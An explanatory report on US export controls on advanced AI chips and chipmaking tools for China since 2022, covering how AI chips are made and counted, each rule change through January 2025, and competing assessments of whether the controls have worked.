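# US chip export controls and China's chip industry: what they show about denying a country computing power

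## AI chips, how they are made and how computing power is counted

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover the machines and components that Chinese firms would need to make such chips themselves, and Washington has revised them repeatedly, usually to tighten them. China has responded with smuggling, computing power rented in other countries, stockpiles, and a domestic industry led by Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics company that designs its own chips, and SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker. People disagree about whether the policy has worked. Much of the disagreement is about how much computing power China has, which nobody can observe directly. Every estimate depends on what an AI chip can do and how the estimator counts computing power.

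### Why AI takes thousands of chips

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, and both training and using it consist mostly of multiplying and adding. In training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when it answers a question. The arithmetic is simple and most of it can be done in parallel, so AI chips, which have thousands of small arithmetic units, do it far faster than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. The best-known AI chips, from the American company Nvidia, are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips.

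The computing power available to train and run AI models is called "compute", and training the largest models takes far more of it than one chip can supply. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated that the largest training run it knew of, for xAI's model Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 16,000 years for the run, and 100,000 of them would need about two months. In practice the run would take longer, because chips that share one model must keep exchanging results, and this takes up more of the time as more chips are added. Developers therefore pack the chips close together and link them with very fast networks.

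### What is inside an AI chip

"Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, properly called a die, or a finished package of several dies. An AI chip in the second sense has one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data and supply it to the logic dies. The logic dies and HBM sit side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon that carries thousands of very short wires between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which came a generation after the H100, have two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Manufacturers cannot make a logic die much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in one package have to add dies.

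Memory matters because processors have long been able to use data faster than memory can supply it. The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases it by stacking dies of ordinary working memory (DRAM) and linking them with connections that run vertically through the stack, so that far more data can reach the processor at once.

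How much this helps depends on whether the chip is training a model or running one. Arithmetic speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each second, usually limits inference, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's long list of numbers from memory again and again, and its arithmetic units stand idle while they wait. Memory has become expensive as a result. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) put HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip in February 2026. By May, a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put memory at nearly two-thirds of component costs. The two shares are of slightly different totals but probably reflect the same trend.

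### Who makes what

*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging. Designers turn a list of requirements into a blueprint for one manufacturing process at one factory, which takes a year or longer for a leading chip. The factory works on round silicon wafers, usually 300 millimetres across. It coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned mask, develops the pattern, etches the material underneath, and repeats the process for the next layer, through hundreds of steps in all. A packaging plant cuts the wafer into dies, tests them and mounts the good ones.

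Most AI chip designers don't own factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that Nvidia-designed chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025.

| Step | Main firms outside China | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu |
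| Making logic dies | TSMC | SMIC |
| Making HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | None yet |

Chinese firms can replace foreign ones much better in some parts of the supply chain than in others. Huawei is a very capable chip designer. Packaging is also a relative Chinese strength, because foreign companies outsourced that work for decades and firms such as JCET learned it by filling their orders. China is further behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States control 97% of production, AI Frontiers reports, and in early 2026 the Chinese memory maker CXMT was producing a generation comparable to one the Korean companies first made in 2016. It was developing a newer generation that would still leave it three or four years behind. The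 Dutch company ASML is the world's only supplier of the finest lithography machines, and Epoch AI does not expect a Chinese equivalent until after 2030.

These steps are the industry's chokepoints, because each has so few suppliers that losing access to them stalls everything downstream. The suppliers are hard to replace partly because firms learn to avoid defects by making chips in volume, which a newcomer has not yet done. A newcomer also lacks the sales that established firms use to fund each new generation, and the three big HBM makers are due to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new plants by 2030. Even to succeed at its own step, a newcomer needs tools and materials from firms that may have stopped selling to it. Nvidia could not get as much HBM as it wanted in late 2025, even though all its suppliers were willing to sell to it.

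This concentration gives a government the opportunity to deny another country computing power. But TSMC, ASML and two of the three HBM makers are not American, so Washington needs either their governments' cooperation or rules that apply to companies abroad. Huawei's Ascend AI chips now come from a separate manufacturing chain built around SMIC, although a teardown of the leading Ascend of 2025 still found logic dies from TSMC and Korean memory.

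### Process nodes, DUV and EUV

Chipmakers improve a logic die mainly by printing smaller transistors, the switches that perform its computations, so that more fit into each square millimetre. They call each generation of manufacturing process a process node and give it a name such as 7 nm or 5 nm, with smaller numbers for newer, denser processes.

How fine a pattern a lithography machine can print depends largely on the wavelength of its light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so they draw finer lines in one pass. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, but older DUV models still go there. A factory that has only DUV machines can make finer features by printing a single layer in several passes, called multipatterning, but this slows production and causes more defects.

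Defects lower yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. One flaw in the wrong place can ruin a die, so a large die is more likely to fail than a small one made on the same line. AI chips have some of the largest dies in the industry, so a factory may make good phone processors with a process that would lose money on AI chips. A working phone chip is therefore limited evidence that a factory can make AI chips profitably.

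Node names need caution. They once referred to a physical dimension, and they are now labels that each company chooses for itself. The process that SMIC calls N+3, its most advanced in mass production, shows the trouble. Several firms have taken apart the same Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, to study it:

- SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, matched its density to TSMC's N6, a refined 7 nm process.
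- TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* placed it clearly beyond SMIC's previous 7 nm process but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.
- The German outlet behind heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* read the TechInsights measurements as closest to improved 7 nm processes such as TSMC's N7.

Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7 nm node in one passage and "5–7 nm" class in another. Tom's Hardware reports that N+3 is not competitive with Intel's 18A, a process whose name suggests 1.8 nm, even though N+3's tightest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than in many of the fast circuits Intel makes on 18A.

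Transistor density is a better guide to a chip process than its name, because the names conflict more than the measurements do. Epoch AI's figures are about 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 224 million for N3P, the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest generation. Density figures also vary by source, and Huawei claims 155 million for its 2025 phone chips in its own roadmap.

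### Counting in H100-equivalents

China's stock of compute mixes chips of very different strength, so counting units tells one little. The usual remedy is to express everything as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the H100-equivalent (H100e) by peak arithmetic speed on 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 manages 1,979 trillion operations a second:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

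A chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half an H100 equivalent (H100e), so a million of them count as 500,000 H100e. The US rules use a related score, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Length matters because halving it makes the numbers less exact but roughly doubles the chip's speed. Developers have found ways to use 8-bit numbers, and sometimes 4-bit ones.

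The unit's weakness is that it counts only arithmetic. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which the company scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, is a useful comparison with Nvidia's B300, the top Blackwell chip. The figures come from Epoch AI, except the B300's 8-bit speed, which follows from IFP's statement that the chip runs three times faster at 4 bits than at 8.

| Peak specification | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Gap |
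|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion | 6.75× |
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,000 trillion | 4,500 trillion | 4.5× |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second | 2× |

The Ascend counts for about 0.5 H100e and the B300 for about 2.3. A developer training a new model would see roughly that gap, while one who mostly serves answers to users might see a gap closer to twofold. Epoch AI assumes the Ascend costs $20,000, which is a guess because Huawei has published no price, and the B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two chips deliver the same bandwidth per dollar. However, Nvidia's software is far more mature, so Huawei's chips probably reach a smaller share of their peak speed in practice.

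Counting in H100e also hides differences in memory between chips from the same maker. The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200's memory delivers 4.8 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on sales to China, has only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts the H20 at that low rate but says it is arguably better than an H100 at inference. A total in H100e will therefore understate how well a country with many H20s can serve chatbot users. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index for inference that also includes memory and communication between chips. By that measure the world's capacity to run AI agents grew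 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

The inputs are uncertain too. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) notes that published speeds for one older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910B, range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The number of chips sold is usually an estimate as well, and in most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for sales, the high end is about twice the low end. Analysts still use the H100e because they need some way to add different chips together, and arithmetic speed is the best single figure they have. The H100e is a better guide to who can train a large model than to who can serve one to a hundred million people.

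### Relative and absolute denial

People who accept the same count can still disagree about whether the controls work, because they have different aims in mind. Relative denial means keeping a country behind the leader. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei nearly doubles its output in 2026, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million, but still produces less than 4% of the compute that Nvidia ships. Absolute denial means keeping a country below a fixed amount of compute, whatever the leader has. To prevent any Chinese developer from training a model on the scale of Grok 4, a government would have to keep each of them well short of the about 100,000 H100s that could finish the run in a few months.

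Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s (H100e). Running together at peak speed, they could perform all the operations of Grok 4's training run in about a week. The real time would be much longer, because no developer has all of the chips and no chip runs at peak speed in practice. But Nvidia's lead of about twenty-five to one does not by itself prevent such a run.

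## The US controls from 2022 to 2025, rule by rule

US export controls usually work by requiring a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of goods, software and technical knowledge, and companies must apply to the bureau for a licence before sending a listed item to certain countries. The bureau also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations. Suppliers need a licence to send them goods covered by US rules, and officials can refuse it.

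In May 2019 the bureau put Huawei on the Entity List, after US prosecutors had accused the company of breaking sanctions on Iran, which it denied. The listing stopped many American firms from selling to Huawei, but it hardly affected the company's best phone processors, which Huawei designed and TSMC made in Taiwan, because they were not American exports. In 2020 the bureau extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. The bureau added SMIC to the list in December.

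A listed company can get around the restrictions by buying through a company that the bureau has not yet listed. In October 2022 the bureau therefore began to control certain kinds of goods for every buyer in China.

### The stated aims

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the controls on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. In it, Under Secretary Alan Estevez said the purpose was to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. The announcement listed uses including weapons design, military planning and the surveillance of citizens.

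The controls still covered civilian buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this by pointing to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, because it believed the policy left exporters unable to tell where a chip would end up. The controls also had a broader aim, which Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had set out in September 2022. He argued that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as it could. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau called the controls consistent with that policy. Keeping such a lead is relative denial, although the bureau pursued it with fixed limits on what each chip could do.

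One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips, which the controls would barely affect. The bureau conceded that some do, but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design need advanced chips. It gave examples but no figures, so the size of the military effect remained a matter of judgement.

### October 2022: chips

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence for any chip that both scored 4,800 or more on a measure of arithmetic power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The bureau would normally refuse the licence.

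The 2022 rule defined the arithmetic score as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Companies complained that "operation" had no agreed meaning, so in 2023 the bureau replaced the score with total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. Nvidia's advertised speeds already count it that way. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 494.5 trillion such steps, while the H20 performs 148 trillion operations, or 74 trillion steps:

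- H100: 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824
- H20: 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368

Using 8-bit numbers gives almost the same scores. The H100 therefore scored more than three times the limit. Nvidia's previous flagship, the A100 of 2020, scored 4,992 and had links of 600 gigabytes a second, so the bureau seems to have set both limits with that chip in mind.

Chips need fast links to train a large model together. Testing for these links probably also helped the bureau avoid restricting gaming cards, which lack them, but it gave Nvidia a simple way to comply. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It later offered the H800, an H100 with its links slowed from 900 to 400. Neither chip needed a licence, and both did 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic as fast as the originals.

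A slower link between chips delays a developer, but how much depends on the software, and engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less data. The bureau concluded that the chips still outside its limits could offer "nearly comparable" training capability.

### October 2022: tools, factories and people

A ban on buying advanced chips would matter less if China could make its own, so the bureau also required licences for specialised machines that deposit very thin layers of metals such as cobalt and tungsten, which form the contacts and wiring of advanced chips. American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are strong in this field.

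It also restricted what sellers could supply to particular factories. Any item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary spare part, needed a licence if the seller knew that it would help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory making any of the following:

- logic chips of the 16 or 14 nm generation or newer, with transistors that rise from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat
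- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of how tightly its lines are packed, of 18 nm or less
- flash storage with 128 layers or more

The bureau presumed it would refuse license applications for Chinese-owned factories, and it reviewed those for factories in China owned by companies from friendly countries case by case. The control was weak because it depended on what the supplier knew about its customer. A Chinese factory could still buy equipment for older chips, and much of that equipment also works for newer ones. Companies later asked the bureau to name the factories it had in mind.

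The controls on people went furthest beyond ordinary trade rules. A "US person", which includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies, needed a licence to ship, arrange shipment of, or service equipment for advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment contained nothing American. This prevented American engineers from keeping Chinese factories running with foreign machines. One commenter pointed out that an engineer could give up American nationality and carry on. The bureau replied that it strongly discouraged this and had no authority over immigration.

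The controls on tools took effect on 7 October, the day they were announced, those on US persons on 12 October, and those on chips on 21 October. The bureau argued that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stock up on machines and parts. But it gave companies that assembled chips in China for customers elsewhere a temporary licence until 7 April 2023.

### The foreign direct product rule

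Under the foreign direct product rule, the US claims control over goods made abroad with American technology. This gives Washington leverage over suppliers such as TSMC, because their factories use American equipment.

Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. TSMC makes its chips with machines that are products of American technology, and the bureau treats the chips as products of that technology too. If the chip exceeds the performance limit and TSMC knows it is going to China, TSMC needs an American licence, even though neither company is American. TSMC has good reason to comply because it cannot run its factories without American machines, parts and service.

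The rule has several versions, each covering certain goods going to certain destinations or buyers. The bureau had already written one for Huawei in 2020. In October 2022 it added versions for advanced chips going to China and for goods going to Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. Another version covered 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. Suppliers already needed licences to send these organisations American goods, and now they needed them for many foreign-made goods as well.

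### October 2023: the gaps in the chip rule

The second chip rule took effect on 17 November 2023 and removed the link-speed test (National Law Review, 2023). In the rule document, the Bureau of Industry and Security told one commenter that it was keeping the test, but the new limits do not include it. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough on its own to require a licence, so both the A800 and the H800 needed one.

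The bureau was also worried about a workaround that nobody needed while the A800 was legal. A chipmaker could sell a larger number of smaller chips, each below 4,800, that added up to the same computing power. To prevent this the bureau introduced performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies in square millimetres

The area counts only dies made with the newer, non-flat transistors. The bureau then divided data-centre chips into two tiers.

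| Tier | Chips covered | What a seller to China had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Apply for a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days for an objection |

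A designer who split a chip with a TPP of 4,800 into three chips of 1,600 each would now need to give each one a die larger than 270 square millimetres to stay out of the upper tier, and larger than 500 to escape both tiers. Spreading so little computing power over so much silicon would make the chips expensive. Chips with a TPP below 1,600 remained uncontrolled at any density, but a buyer would need many of them, each with its own memory and packaging.

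Nvidia responded with the H20, which uses the H100's 814-square-millimetre die with most of its arithmetic power disabled, giving it a density of 2.9. It fell below the lower tier's thresholds by 32 points of TPP on one test and by 0.3 of density on the other. The table applies both rules to Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
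|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

With the link test gone, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed. Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, so Nvidia also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which is why it is so good at inference. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until Washington began requiring one in April 2025. When the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its review of some faster chips in January 2026, it capped their memory bandwidth.

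The remaining changes of October 2023 dealt with buyers outside China. Chinese companies had been using foreign subsidiaries to buy restricted chips and run data centres abroad. The bureau extended the chip licence requirement to several groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to any company with headquarters or a parent in China, wherever it operated. It would normally approve applications for most of these countries, so the requirement mainly let officials see who was buying. The bureau did not restrict renting computing power, but it asked cloud companies whether they should have to check their customers' identities.

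### Japan, the Netherlands and the tool controls

The controls on tools had a different gap, because Japanese or Dutch competitors might sell Chinese factories the machines that American companies could not. ASML could still ship DUV machines to China, although the Dutch government had withheld permission to ship EUV ones since 2019.

Washington reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July and covered 23 types of equipment, for cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and other steps. They did not name China, but they required individual approval for exports to it. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September and covered some deposition equipment and ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin film of water to get finer patterns. The allies' controls came nine to eleven months after the American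 ones.

In October 2023 the bureau added more machines to its list and extended US rules to some of ASML's older ones. A foreign product that contains American parts normally falls under US rules for China only if those parts make up more than a quarter of its value. The bureau lowered that threshold to zero for certain DUV machines going to advanced Chinese factories, unless the exporting country had its own control. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced a control on the machines concerned, ASML's NXT:1970i and 1980i, and so took back the licensing decision from the US government.

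### December 2024: memory, more tools and named factories

By late 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's stated concern had shifted from what China could buy to what it could build. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) quotes the Chinese goal of an "independent and controllable" chip industry and treats that goal as a threat in itself.

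The clearest omission from the earlier rules was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies could still buy from South Korea and put beside their own logic dies. The bureau now required a licence for HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which covered every stack then in production. The limit did not apply to memory already inside a finished AI chip, which fell under the chip thresholds, so companies could still ship the H20 to China with its HBM. Sellers had until 31 December to comply, and Chinese companies had already been stockpiling HBM.

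The bureau had found that Chinese factories kept buying foreign chipmaking machines that depended on American technology, so it added two more versions of the foreign direct product rule. One covered particular advanced machines going to anyone in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The other covered a much wider range of equipment, but only for specified companies on the Entity List that were involved in advanced chipmaking.

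Both rules applied to a machine if it contained a single chip made with American equipment, even if it had no other American connection. Because American equipment is so common in chip factories, the bureau told exporters to presume that any chip qualified. Almost every modern machine contains a chip, so on paper the rules covered practically any foreign machine of the listed types.

In practice diplomacy narrowed the claim considerably. The bureau exempted most exports from countries that belong to the international export control agreements and can restrict the tools under their own rules. Its list of such countries includes Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore still largely decided which machines ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, could sell. For sales to companies on the list of specially restricted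 buyers, the bureau would normally consider a licence case by case if an uncontrolled foreign machine did the same job as the controlled one, presumably because refusal would just give the sale to another supplier.

A companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies. This answered the requests for names, since a supplier could now look up a factory instead of working out what it made. The bureau also clarified that the digital keys that unlock or renew chip-design software need the same licence as the software itself.

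### January 2025: foundries and the rest of the world

The controls on chips made by foundries depended on customers telling the truth. A foundry knows the process it uses to make a chip and can estimate the number of transistors, but it may not know how fast the finished product will be, and its contract may forbid it to examine the design. Since 2023 the bureau had told foundries to be suspicious of orders for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A dishonest customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

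The bureau described this risk as "not hypothetical". In late 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei AI chip. TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. In January 2025 the bureau added 16 more organisations, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore.

The accompanying Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof. From 31 January foundries had to presume that a logic die made on a 16 or 14 nm process or newer belonged to the restricted AI chips, unless they could show otherwise. They could do so in several ways:

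- The designer was on the bureau's list of approved companies, or met its criteria for an authorised designer.
- The foundry packaged the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and confirmed that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on the bureau's approved list confirmed the same thing.

The advantage of this approach is that a foundry always knows which process it used, and it or a trusted packager can count the transistors. The burden falls on small designers without approved status, who have to document ordinary chips as though they were suspect.

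The last of the January rules, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was the widest. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for close allies and for buyers who met security conditions. The bureau wanted to stop smugglers from diverting chips through third countries and Chinese companies from using data centres there. It capped most countries' total purchases from 2025 to 2027 at 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP per chip. No earlier rule had limited the total computing power a country could buy.

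The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) made the framework effective on 13 January and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May, the new Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. The worldwide licence requirement and the ceilings were therefore never enforced, and exports of AI chips to third countries stayed under the narrower requirements of October 2023.

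## Four views of what the controls have achieved

After the Trump administration dropped the diffusion framework, it loosened some controls and tightened others. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. In November 2026 it began requiring data centres abroad to get a licence before renting large amounts of Nvidia computing power to Chinese companies, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. People have defended both decisions by pointing to what has happened since 2022. Four views of that record recur in the debate, and some writers hold more than one.

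### The controls are working

Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, makes the fullest case that the controls work. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, published his article after the H200 announcement, which he opposed. His main premise is that computing power is the only real advantage the United States has in AI, because he thinks China equals or beats it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Training a leading model takes more compute every year, so a country whose chip supply grows slowly falls further behind.

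McGuire then estimates how short of chips China is. He takes each chip's performance from the product roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. Nobody outside Huawei knows how many chips it makes, so he generously assumes that its output started at twice the highest public estimate and grows quickly. Even then, Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% as much in 2027.

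He argues that the controls leave Huawei dependent on SMIC and keep SMIC from moving well beyond 7 nm. He also notes that Huawei's roadmap listed chips for 2026 with a lower TPP than the best chip it was already selling. He suspects that SMIC was struggling to make powerful chips in volume, and that TSMC may have made most of the earlier ones. He concludes that Huawei is "evidence that the controls are working".

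Beijing has at times blocked its own companies from buying American chips such as the H20, which fits poorly with this account of a country that badly needs them. McGuire calls this "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. He infers this mainly from the size of the shortage, so the explanation won't persuade anyone who doubts that the shortage is so severe.

Chris Miller, a professor at Tufts University who wrote *Chip War*, thinks the 2022 decision "looks prescient" because American technology companies have since spent heavily on the chips that Chinese companies could not buy. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, he sees Chinese use of data centres in Southeast Asia as a symptom of shortage at home, and he expects the November 2026 rule to make that shortage worse.

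Some people in the Chinese industry agree about the near future. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, describes the combined effect of the new rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation as a short-term "total lockdown". Distillation means training a model to imitate the output of a stronger one.

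Blablová and Rahman (2025) take a milder position in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, written for Epoch AI. They think the controls make training frontier models much more expensive for Chinese developers, probably for the rest of the decade, but don't prevent it. They found that the specifications of Huawei's chips were catching up, but that low production and poor software limited the chips in practice.

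If McGuire is right, Huawei's output should keep falling as a percentage of Nvidia's, and Chinese companies should buy any good American chip that both governments allow. Miller also expects Chinese models to fall further behind. The prediction about Huawei's output already looks doubtful, because Miller puts it at 4% of Nvidia's in 2027, twice the figure in McGuire's generous case. The two may have counted differently, and 4% is still very little. Both figures measure only relative denial, because they compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's.

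### The controls gave China's chipmakers their customers

For decades the Chinese government urged companies to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly preferred foreign ones, which were better. In *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that the controls changed this. Their premise is that China's chip industry had plenty of public money but lacked willing customers.

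A company that fears losing its foreign supplier has its own reason to try a domestic one, even if the product is worse. Its orders bring the domestic supplier revenue, and its engineers report problems. Likewise, a Chinese chip factory that fears losing American machines tests Chinese ones. The CSIS paper argues that the controls may therefore achieve what decades of industrial policy could not. It accepts that the controls have slowed China in the short run but warns that a short-term advantage may be all the United States gets.

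*Geopolitical Monitor*, an international affairs publication, puts more weight on the unpredictability of US policy. Washington stopped sales of the H20, partly resumed them, and then offered to consider H200 sales case by case. The publication says Chinese companies learned from this that they "cannot reliably build on the US stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. On this account, selling more chips to China would not undo the damage, because buyers would still have to plan for another ban.

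Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes a different view and wants permission to sell to China. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* quotes him as saying in October 2025, "We went from 95% market share to 0%". He called the policy a mistake that had cost America one of the largest markets in the world. In prepared testimony reported in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang tells Congress he didn't believe affair partner was spy* (2026), he says that not every sale should be permitted, but that America is stronger when its companies compete and win.

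Huang has a commercial interest, since Nvidia loses the sales. Miller adds that a thriving Chinese AI industry would make Nvidia less dependent on a few powerful American customers. Huang has also been unreliable on chip diversion. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026 he would not tell two House committees whether he stood by such statements, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee. He was answering questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for allegedly diverting chips to China. He had been in a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia and Megaspeed deny wrongdoing.

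Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, presents the sanctions as a failure. *Huawei is becoming more indispensable for China's AI* (Bradsher and Satariano) describes a gilded hallway at Huawei's headquarters that executives call the "Trump Corridor". *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) quotes Ren as saying of Trump, "Pass on our thanks to him." Ren has a commercial interest in this view, because Huawei sells the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips and gains customers when Nvidia is restricted.

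Ren's thanks were for the campaign against Huawei in Trump's first term, which came before the chip controls of 2022. He also remembers that period as a fight to survive, according to UDN's *任正非紐時專訪 稱「大陸晶片超越美是時間問題」*, a Taiwanese account of the interview.

This implies that Chinese companies will go on choosing domestic chips and machines even when Washington lets them buy American ones, and that Chinese suppliers will improve faster than they did before the controls. The longer-range forecasts are vaguer. Ren calls overtaking the United States a matter of time. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, David Shin of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses expects the controls to speed up China's drive to make its own chips "no matter how long it takes". Nobody can prove an undated forecast wrong, so a more useful test is what Chinese buyers do when they have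 a choice.

### The controls work where Washington enforces them

In late summer 2023, less than a year after the first rules, Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on a 7 nm process. Many people first concluded that the controls had failed. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), writing for SemiAnalysis in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, agreed, but they blamed the way Washington had written and enforced the rules.

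Patel and colleagues alleged that SMIC was lying to its suppliers, ordering machines for 28 nm production, which the rules allowed, and using them to make 7 nm chips. The lithography restrictions had a similar loophole, because they still allowed sales of the DUV model that TSMC had used to mass-produce its own 7 nm chips.

They concluded that a stricter embargo could have stopped the Chinese chip industry "in its tracks". They said this would require, among other measures, ending sales of immersion DUV machines, servicing of machines already in China, and supplies of masks and light-sensitive chemicals. Chinese factories use the same supplies to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so American, Japanese and Dutch companies would lose a great deal of legitimate business.

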